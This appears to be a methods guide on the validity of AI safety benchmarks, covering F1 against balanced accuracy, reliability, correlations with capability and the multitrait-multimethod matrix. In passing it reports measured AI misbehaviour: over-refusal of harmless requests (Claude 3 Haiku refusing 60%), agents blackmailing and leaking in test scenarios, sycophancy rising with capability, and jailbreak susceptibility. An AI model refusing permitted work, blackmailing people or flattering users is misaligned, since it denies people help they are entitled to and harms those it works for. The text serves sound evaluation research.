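Some scoring rules give a respectable result to a model that exercises no judgement. F1, the official score of R-Judge, is one example. Suppose a share p of the benchmark's records is unsafe and a model labels every record "unsafe":

1. Its recall, the share of unsafe records that it flags, is 1.
2. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is p.
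3. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 2p/(1 + p).

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The problem gets worse as p rises. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the constant answer would score 0.95.

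Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of recall and specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, for any p. The table compares this constant answer with two real models. The recall figures for both models and the F1 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, follow from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

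| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The two models have almost the same F1, but Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly everything, while o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm and misses almost half of the unsafe records. Specificity alone doesn't penalize missed unsafe records, so a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score.

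Refusal benchmarks that contain only harmful requests have the same weakness, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. When Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, every model refused at least 83% of the harmful ones, but Claude 3 Haiku also refused 60% of the harmless ones. The group with the fourth refusal benchmark could add harmless requests framed as fiction and average the success rates on the two kinds of request. Before running any real model, the group should work out what score its rule gives to a model that always refuses, one that always complies and one that answers at random.

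### Three ways to estimate reliability

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in models' scores reflects true differences between them and 30% is error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a convention in psychology that a reliability above 0.7 is acceptable. The estimate depends on which parts of the measurement the group repeats.

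| Method | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves | Luck in the choice of items | Anything both halves share, such as the grader and prompt wording |
| Repeated runs | Randomness in the models' answers | Luck in the choice of items; consistent grading errors |
| Second grader | Differences between graders | Mistakes that both graders make; luck in the choice of items |

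*Split halves.* The group divides the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Each half has only half the items, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full benchmark. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. Wang and colleagues averaged 50 random splits of AgentHarm's 44 tasks and got 0.93, or 0.96 after correction. When they correlated scores on their blackmail scenarios with scores on their leaking scenarios, they got only 0.54, or 0.70 after correction. Variants of the same request should go into the same half, or the correlation will be too high.

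Even a reliability of 0.96 leaves some doubt about how individual models rank. When Wang and colleagues resampled AgentHarm's tasks, a model in the top quarter dropped out of it 21% of the time.

Comparing split halves also provides little evidence of the grader's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about KR-20, a related statistic for items marked right or wrong. If one AI grader marks everything with one prompt, the data contain no variation between graders, so a high value can't show that the grader is reliable.

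*Repeated runs.* Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and help on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the wording is). An AI grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. On average, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all randomness, it changed for 5% to 12% of them, partly because the grader was inconsistent.

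These unstable requests have little effect on a benchmark's total score if the benchmark is large. Even if each one were a coin toss between refusal and help, a model's refusal rate over 876 requests would have a standard deviation of only √(0.25 × 0.25/876), or 0.8 percentage points, from run to run. With 100 requests, it would be 2.5 points. Larsen's models refused 78.5%, 79.3%, 81.3% and 92.5% of the time, so a rerun of a 100-item benchmark could easily reorder the lowest three.

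The group with the fourth benchmark shouldn't assume that models will answer its requests as consistently as direct ones. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that models replied less consistently to requests of several sentences, and a request presented as a scene in a novel is usually that long.

Each repeat also has to be a new run, not a stored copy of an earlier response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent answers to AI graders three times through a service that stored earlier responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings came back as exact copies, which made the graders look almost perfectly consistent. Checking the identifier attached to each response revealed the problem.

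A single grader is somewhat inconsistent when it marks the same answers again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are for quality ratings of individual answers, and a benchmark's average over hundreds of answers would be steadier.

Averaging over more answers doesn't help if a grader consistently favours some models. In Larsen's study, two graders gave the same label to 89.1% of replies. This overstates their reliability because most replies were refusals, and the graders would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.62. One grader also found about 50% more full compliances than the other. A grader's strictness affects the ranking only if it differs between models.

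Anand puts this into a formula. The error variance of a model's score is, in simplified form:

σ²(model × item)/items + σ²(model × grader)/graders + σ²(rest)/(items × graders)

The middle term, for graders that favour particular models, doesn't shrink as items are added. With one grader and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed σ²(model)/(σ²(model) + σ²(model × grader)). Anand estimated this limit for MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, with graders rating answers from 0 to 5. It was 0.60 across nine graders, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 across the six current ones. When graders chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986 on a set of benchmark items.

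These results are about chat quality, and it is usually easier to judge whether a model refused. The few checks on safety benchmarks are reassuring. Wang and colleagues regraded their jailbreak test and their blackmail and leaking scenarios with a different AI model, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.98 and 0.97. Desai and colleagues replaced the grader on four refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, and none of their main statistics changed by more than 0.06. Two AI graders can still make the same mistake, so people should also label a sample of the replies.

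Reliability also depends on which models are in the panel. If it is 0.90 across a wide range of models, true differences account for 0.90 of the score variance and error for 0.10. Among models whose true scores have half the standard deviation, the true variance falls to a quarter, 0.225. If the error variance stays the same, reliability is 0.225/0.325, or 0.69. High reliability on a panel of weak and strong models therefore doesn't show that the score ranks the strongest ones reliably.

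### How noise lowers a correlation

Independent noise spreads the scores on each benchmark further apart without making the two benchmarks move together any more than before. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Unreliable scores lower the correlation between benchmarks, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If two benchmarks measure exactly the same construct with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, their true correlation is 1, but their observed correlation will be only √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. The second would usually pass as new under the group's redundancy threshold of 0.8. A fairer threshold would be 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60.

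The same limit applies to real benchmarks. Given the split-half figures above, AgentHarm scores could correlate with scores on the blackmail and leaking scenarios at no more than about √(0.96 × 0.70), or 0.82, even if both measured the same construct.

The group can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. In the example, an observed correlation of 0.60 between the two benchmarks gives an estimated true correlation of 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. But the correction also magnifies the uncertainty. With 18 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from 0.19 to 0.83. After correction it runs from 0.25 to beyond 1, so the group can't rule out that the benchmarks are duplicates.

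The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. Split-half estimates miss errors from graders and reruns, so they tend to overstate reliability and make the correction too small. The formula also assumes that errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated. If one AI grader marks both and favours the same models each time, its bias raises the observed correlation. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations and gives a rough estimate for rank correlations. The group should report the observed and corrected correlations together.

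### Failed outputs and the direction of scoring

A benchmark can be highly reliable and still give misleading scores, because a model that fails in the same way every time gets the same score. One common cause of such failures is output that the scoring program can't use.

Wang and colleagues calculated each model's resistance in three ways on InjecAgent, the test of planted instructions, where the share of usable outputs ranged from 39% to 100%.

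| Model | Usable outputs | Unusable ignored | Unusable counted as successful attacks | Unusable counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores as either far less safe than Gemini 2.5 Flash or slightly safer, depending on how unusable outputs are counted, which few leaderboard readers would look up. More capable models tended to produce more usable outputs (correlation 0.55), so counting unusable outputs as safe favours weak models. But even a strong model can produce mostly unusable outputs. GPT-5 gave usable labels for only 20% of R-Judge's records, and Wang and colleagues left it out because they required 90%.

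Desai and colleagues replaced unusable answers with new ones until less than 10% of a model's answers were unusable. They dropped a model's score on a benchmark only if more than 75% stayed unusable, so a model could in principle keep a score with most of its answers missing. They also found that bAbI, a reasoning test, had faulty items. Its instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Reading the items that almost every model fails is an easy way to find such errors.

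An agent can also score as safe because it is incapable of completing harmful tasks, not because it refuses them. AgentHarm's safety score, as Wang and colleagues calculate it, is 1 minus the share of a harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of their 18 models, at 0.89, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it refused the tasks or failed at them. When another AI model judged how often each agent had refused in the same transcripts, the refusal rate correlated at only 0.69 with the official score.

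A failed attempt at a harmful task does no immediate harm, but a more capable model that is equally willing might succeed. If the group's claim is about refusal, it should score refusals directly. Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, so its low score partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

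Before comparing benchmarks, the group should convert every score so that higher means safer, because some benchmarks report the share of attacks that succeed and others the share that fail. Otherwise, a near-duplicate scored in the opposite direction will show a correlation of −0.85 instead of 0.85, which looks like a striking trade-off.

For the fourth refusal benchmark, the group could sort replies into refusals, useful help, failed attempts and unusable output, and publish each model's share of each. It can then recompute the ranking three times, first counting failed attempts and unusable output as safe, then counting them as unsafe, then leaving them out. If the benchmark correlates weakly with the suite under only one of these rules, the scoring rule is the more likely explanation for the weak correlation.

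Models with no score need a similar check. Wang and colleagues had no valid AgentHarm result for two of their models, so they tried a grid of possible scores for both. The correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was 0.72 without these models and ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 across the grid.

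## Comparing the new score with general capability

Once the research group's benchmark gives reliable scores, the group can check whether capability results already rank models the same way. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a benchmark's scores rise whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety work.

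### Computing the correlation

The method needs one panel of models, all run on several capability benchmarks and on the safety benchmark.

1. Put the capability results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, with squares that add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one that spreads the models' weighted totals furthest apart.
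4. Calculate each model's weighted total, which is its capability score.
5. Convert the safety score so that higher means safer, and compute its rank correlation with the capability score.

The weights w are the leading eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix, and the capability scores are Bw, where B is the standardised table.

Here is an invented example with five models and the fourth refusal benchmark, whose harmful requests are all framed as fiction. The first three score columns show the percentage of correct answers.

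| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Capability score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 50 | −2.06 | 0.80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | −1.20 | 0.55 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 55 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 65 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 60 | 2.06 | 0.90 |

The first principal component accounts for 85% of the variance in the standardised scores. Its weights are 0.62 for knowledge, 0.57 for maths and 0.54 for reasoning. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean on knowledge and on maths, and 1.41 above it on reasoning. Its capability score is therefore 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 1.41, or 1.61.

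From lowest to highest, capability ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, and refusal ranks them B, D, C, A, E. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. The group might conclude that its benchmark measures something other than capability. But suppose model A refused only half of the requests, and another 30% of its replies were so confused that the scoring rule counted them as refusals. If the group corrects A's refusal rate to 0.50, the correlation rises to 0.90. (Five models are far too few for a real study. The 95% interval around 0.30 would run from about −0.79 to 0.93.)

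A plain average of the standardised scores would rank these five models in the same order. The principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others, which makes little difference when they all correlate fairly well. Wang and colleagues use a plain average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Desai and colleagues' results also give some support for using a single number for capability. They found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlate as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability.

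### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues ran the method on 26 chat models and, separately, on 27 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. All the models had openly available weights. The capability score came from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models.

The models and capability tests are now old. GPT-4o, which the study left out of its main analysis, already scored 100% on one of the 12 tests and above 90% on three others. A group starting now needs harder tests to distinguish strong models.

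The paper reports correlations as percentages, so its 78.7% for MT-Bench, the conversation benchmark, is a correlation of 0.787, not a share of variance. The table shows selected results, and a higher score always means safer.

| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | not reported |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
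| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventure games) | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped sentences) | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| | Discrim-Eval (decisions about loans, transplants and so on) | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Calibration | Brier score on MMLU | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | RMS calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 | 0.03 |
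| Robustness | ANLI (inference questions written to fool older models) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −0.89 | −0.91 |

The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on MMLU instead of the capability score. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with capability or training compute.

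Benchmarks in the same area often correlated with capability in opposite directions. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms in ETHICS but behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. They were better at ANLI's tricky questions but slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence against deciding by argument which benchmarks are really about safety. People had offered plausible reasons for and against treating each area as separate from capability, but those reasons did not predict the correlations.

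Averages can also hide differences within a single benchmark. HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up content, had a correlation with capability of 0.57 overall, but the correlation was 0.18 for its question-answering part and 0.89 for its dialogue part.

Ren and colleagues write that their findings generally don't change markedly for base models. This is true for much of the table, but not for CrowS-Pairs, where the correlation changes sign, or for jailbreaks, where it goes from −0.31 to −0.79. A likely reason is that a base model has had little or no training to refuse, so how much harmful help it gives depends mostly on its capability. Safety training changes some models much more than others. A group studying refusal should therefore analyze base models and safety-trained models separately.

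### How scoring changes the correlation

The calibration results show how much depends on the scoring formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, is a common measure of this, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no outcome it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

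Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. Three invented models that always state the same confidence make the problem visible:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, perfectly calibrated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
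| Strong, perfectly calibrated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong, overconfident | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets a much better Brier score than the weak model whose confidence is exactly right. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first part of the Brier score, avoids this problem. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays about the same.

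TruthfulQA has a similar problem when models write their own answers, because a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Among chat models, the score's correlation with capability is 0.33 when answers are scored only for truthfulness and 0.73 when they must also be informative.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence in R-Judge. Across the 20 models, specificity correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, while balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 and the official F1 score at 0.76. The choice of capability test also mattered, since balanced accuracy correlated with GPQA at only 0.49. A claim about whether R-Judge measures capability is therefore incomplete without naming both the R-Judge score and the capability test.

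### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues give two reference points for judging a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability. Among their chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, with a standard deviation of 0.143. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is no more distinct from capability than capability benchmarks are from one another. They call correlations below 0.40 low.

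The figure of 0.675 is a low threshold for calling a safety benchmark redundant. It comes from pairs of single benchmarks, each with its own noise, whereas the method compares a safety benchmark with a combination of 12, in which much of the noise cancels out. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with the combined score at 0.83 on average, and only MATH, a mathematics test, correlated less strongly than MT-Bench did. Those correlations are inflated because each of the 12 is part of the combined score, so comparing a safety benchmark with them makes it look less redundant. A fairer comparison would leave out one capability benchmark at a time, build the score from the other 11, and correlate the omitted benchmark with that score.

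Both cut-offs are imprecise because the correlations are uncertain. If the 26 chat models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787, and from 0.01 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.40. A benchmark just inside the "low" range could therefore be as strongly correlated with capability as two capability benchmarks are with each other. The true intervals are wider because eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, and so are not independent.

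A developer checking for redundancy should ignore the sign of the correlation, because a reversed ranking is just as predictable as a matching one. Desai and colleagues use absolute values for this reason when they ask which concept a benchmark is closest to. Ren and colleagues instead describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI (−0.50) and sycophancy (−0.67) as low. This suits their purpose, because nobody can present a larger model as safer on a benchmark where larger models do worse.

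### Cause, quality and negative correlations

A high correlation doesn't show that capability causes the safety score. The benchmark may require the same skills as a capability test. More capable models also tend to be newer, and developers have had more time and more safety research to draw on when training them, so the two scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. Critics of the method raised this objection and added that a researcher could lower the correlation on purpose by choosing models with unusual safety training.

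One of the study's authors accepted much of this in an online reply. The author wrote that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used, and may not persist in stronger models or under new training methods. The author still defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models get larger, and thought the method works best when all the models have had the same kind of training. The paper recommends rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

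This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the conclusion. With a correlation of 0.8, the developer could have predicted most of the ranking for these models from their capability scores, but can't infer from the correlation what the benchmark measures. The developer may still have reason to keep running the benchmark, because a new training method could produce a capable model that does badly on it.

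A low correlation with general capability also does not show that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues make this point about the bias benchmarks, whose low correlations suggest only that something other than capability, not necessarily bias, affects the scores.

Negative correlations with capability may deserve the most attention from safety researchers. If sycophancy gets worse as models get more capable, it will probably keep getting worse unless someone acts to reduce it. It is therefore worth measuring even though capability explains about 45% of the variance in the ranking (0.67 squared). A developer may reasonably keep a benchmark that adds only moderate information about the order of models, because the absolute score still matters at each release.

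### Controlling for scale and release date

Partial correlation is the usual way to separate these explanations. If x is the safety score, y the capability score and z the release date, the correlation left after removing the date from both scores is:

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose safety correlates with capability at 0.6 and with release date at 0.7, and capability correlates with release date at 0.8. The partial correlation between safety and capability, controlling for release date, is (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.51 × 0.36), or 0.09. Nearly all of the original correlation could come from both improving over time.

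For rank correlations, Wang and colleagues use a version in three steps:

1. Replace every score by its rank, giving tied models the average of their ranks.
2. Regress each of the two scores of interest on the control and keep the residuals, the part that the control doesn't predict.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The same steps work with several controls, but each added control increases the standard error. For an ordinary partial correlation with n models and k controls, the standard error in Fisher's formula is 1/√(n − k − 3). With 12 models, using three controls instead of none raises it from 0.33 to 0.41.

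Scale is harder to separate from capability than date is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BBH, a set of reasoning tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, and the average correlation between the residuals was 0.48. Model size therefore explains part of the agreement between capability tests, but well under half. It explained 52% of the variance in scores on one task and only 12% on another.

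The overlap was much greater in the *Safetywashing* data, where base models' capability scores correlated at 0.965 with training compute. The paper estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Removing compute from the capability score would leave only about 7% of its rank variance. A group with such a panel can't tell whether a safety score follows capability or scale, and it should say so instead of reporting whichever partial correlation looks better. Many panels don't allow this check because some developers don't publish model sizes. Even *Safetywashing* had compute estimates for only 21 of its 26 chat models.

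Controlling for a noisy measure of capability removes too little of capability's effect on the new score, as in the thermometer example. Kearns points out that principal component analysis has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark, such as trouble with its answer format, so these errors can end up in the capability score. Correcting this requires a better measure of capability rather than a larger panel.

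These controls help to explain a correlation, but a developer deciding whether a score is redundant needs a different calculation. Anyone can look up a model's release date, its capability results and often its size. By Sechrest's stricter standard, the new benchmark has to improve on all of this information combined. The group should therefore regress the safety score on capability, date and size together and report R². In the example above, date and capability together explain 49% of the variance in the safety score, and date alone explains almost exactly as much. The date would not help to predict differences among models released in the same month.

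### Capability and harmful conduct in agents

The best example of a correlation that changes with the panel is the one that Wang and colleagues found between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, which went from −0.44 on 21 models to −0.16 on 40. The larger panel includes the first 21 models, so the results for the added models are more informative (the first figure here is −0.45 because the researchers rescaled capability on the combined panel):

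| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel, released 2024–25 | 21 | −0.45 |
| First group added | 6 | 0.54 |
| Second group added | 13 | 0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | 0.07 |
| Everything combined | 40 | −0.16 |

In the first panel, more capable models appeared more inclined to blackmail people, though the interval for the correlation, −0.85 to 0.09, included zero. The added models show no such pattern. The data don't establish that the relationship has disappeared in newer models. The estimated change in the correlation from the first panel to the combined one is 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.78.

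A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the result. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the combined panel, with the same number from each developer as in the original, the median correlation was −0.17.

The larger panel shows that capability results can't replace this score, at least if we treat the models as independent. Its interval runs from −0.54 to 0.22. Correcting for the conduct score's reliability of about 0.70 lowers the group's redundancy threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67, and the whole interval is closer to zero than that. On the original 21 models the interval reached −0.85, so redundancy was still possible. Adding models did not settle whether the relation had changed.

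On the combined panel, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores but score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. A developer who chose among them by capability would learn almost nothing about this behaviour.

The correlation with capability also depends on which outcome is measured. Among 20 of the original models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference of about 1.0 had an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so it is much better established than the change between panels. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 on the original panel and 0.34 on 41 models, but this change is also uncertain. Because no single correlation between capability and safety applies to every benchmark, the group has to measure the correlation for its own.

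The capability score in this study covers only knowledge and reasoning in question-and-answer form. Skill at planning or using tools could explain some of the remaining differences. For a benchmark that tests agents, the group should add at least one capability measure of models acting as agents, preferably in the same kind of environment.

### New benchmarks that report their own capability correlation

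Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built such a comparison into a new benchmark, PhoneSafety, which contains 700 risky moments in phone use. In one, the user has asked an agent to download a song, and the screen shows a paid subscription. The agent can act safely by asking the user, act unsafely by subscribing, or do nothing relevant, for example by tapping elsewhere. Most scoring rules would count this last outcome as harmless.

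The researchers tested eight agents and calculated Pearson correlations between their results on the new benchmark and their success on ordinary phone tasks. The share of moments at which an agent took any relevant action had a correlation of 0.91 with ordinary success. The share of safe choices among those actions had a correlation of only 0.24. The researchers concluded that failure to act is a sign of low capability and that capability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

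AutoGLM, the weakest agent, shows why it matters to distinguish safe actions from harmless outcomes. It caused no harm at 90.5% of the moments, the second-best result of the eight agents, but it took the safe action at only 19.0% and did nothing relevant at 71.5%. If we count every harmless outcome as safe, the score's correlation with ordinary success is almost exactly zero, which would usually be taken to mean that the score is independent of capability.

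But the result for safe choices depends heavily on the same agent. Recalculating from the published figures for each agent gives the right-hand column:

| PhoneSafety score | Correlation with ordinary success, all eight agents | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Takes any relevant action | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Chooses safely when it acts | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Causes no harm | −0.01 | 0.70 |

Even with all eight agents included, the rank correlation between ordinary success and safe choices is 0.61, because ranks limit the influence of one very weak agent. Eight agents are too few to show whether safe choices are independent of capability. The three-way scoring is still a clear improvement because it doesn't count an agent's incompetence as caution.

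*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared the harmful behaviour that models develop during reinforcement learning (training by reward) with their capability scores. The intervals for the correlation excluded zero in all three training environments, and the sign in each environment stayed the same when any one model was left out. But the correlation depended heavily on the lowest-performing model, Qwen-0.5B.

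For the fourth refusal benchmark, the group should plot refusal against capability, with every model labeled, before reporting any correlation. It should then recompute the correlation twice, once without the weakest model and once without counting confused replies as refusals. If either change shifts the correlation as much as it did in the PhoneSafety data, the group needs more models before it can say how its score relates to capability.

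## Comparing the new score with other safety benchmarks

Even if capability results can't predict a new safety score, it may still duplicate another safety score. The research group therefore correlates its benchmark with other safety benchmarks and checks whether the correlations are high where they should be, given what the group claims to measure. A new refusal benchmark, for example, should correlate more strongly with other refusal benchmarks than with benchmarks of sycophancy, bias or privacy. Because benchmarks that share a format can correlate even when they measure different things, the group has to sort them by method as well as by what they measure.

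### Building the matrix

1. Run every model in the panel on every benchmark, and convert each score so that higher means safer.
2. Compute the rank correlation for every pair. With k benchmarks there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten benchmarks give 45.
3. Order the rows and columns by construct, and within each construct by method, such as multiple choice or free text with an AI grader.
4. Average the correlations within each block and report their range, because 0.6 and −0.6 average to zero.
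5. Repeat the calculation after removing the capability score from every benchmark. Otherwise two safety benchmarks may agree only because capable models do well on both.

If some scores are missing, the group testing the new benchmark should state the number of models used for each correlation. It should also expect a few correlations to be statistically significant by chance. If the new benchmark is unrelated to all 40 others, for example, about two of the 40 correlations will be significant at the usual 5% level.

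The new benchmark's own row matters most, and its entries fall into four groups. The table gives invented averages for two cases.

| The new benchmark's average correlation with | If the construct matters most | If the format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmarks, same format | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Refusal benchmarks, different format | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Other safety benchmarks, same format | 0.25 | 0.55 |
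| Other safety benchmarks, different format | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in both cases, so only the two middle rows can distinguish them. A group that compares its benchmark only with refusal benchmarks in the same format and other safety benchmarks in a different format would see 0.65 and 0.10 in either case. It might conclude that the benchmark measures refusal, even though the format could explain the whole difference.

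Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix:

- Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method.
- It should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share only a method.
- The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. If refusal is closer to privacy than to sycophancy in multiple-choice tests, the same should hold in free text.

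They thought the second requirement was almost too obvious to state, yet found that published tests often failed it and that most failed the third. In a 1934 study, pupils rated their classmates, who also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores. Those scores had a reliability of only 0.28, but noise alone would have allowed a correlation of about 0.48.

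Another of their examples, a test from the same period, was supposed to measure a new construct called "social intelligence". Its parts included memory for faces and sense of humour. Three of these parts correlated with one another at 0.28 on average, but with three parts of an ordinary mental ability test at 0.36. These figures don't support treating social intelligence as a separate trait. A new safety benchmark should be compared in the same way with the benchmarks it is supposed to differ from.

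### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues applied this approach to AI benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They began with 17 capability benchmarks in four groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks in seven groups: refusal, over-refusal (declining harmless requests), detection of unsafe content, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt.

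After dropping the four saturated benchmarks and the four that were sensitive to answer format, they had 48 left, which give 1,128 pairs.

Benchmarks with the same label agreed well when they measured capabilities, but often did not when they measured safety. The average correlation was 0.29 higher within capability constructs than within safety constructs. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations varied widely, and many were near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

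The capability benchmarks met the first of Campbell and Fiske's requirements but discriminated poorly between reasoning and knowledge, which overlap as described earlier. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had a related problem, because they correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety constructs. But the average difference was only 0.04 (ignoring signs), which is too small to show that any particular benchmark measures capability.

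For single benchmarks, Desai and colleagues use what they call a relabeling statistic:

mean |correlation| with another construct's benchmarks − mean |correlation| with its own construct's benchmarks

A positive value means that the benchmark fits the other label better. One bias score, BBQ-accuracy, had a value of 0.15 in favour of reasoning. If the fourth refusal benchmark correlated at 0.48 with reasoning benchmarks and at 0.30 with refusal benchmarks, its value would be 0.18, and the group would have to explain why the benchmark should count as a refusal test.

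The broad labels limit what weak agreement can show. One group includes a benchmark whose builders wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another whose builders wrote of a "content safety dataset". Desai and colleagues say they don't treat low correlations as evidence of bad construction, because many safety constructs may have several dimensions. Researchers with a new refusal benchmark can still use their released data as a reference. If the existing refusal benchmarks have an average correlation of, say, 0.3 with one another, a new one that also averages 0.3 with them is typical of the group.

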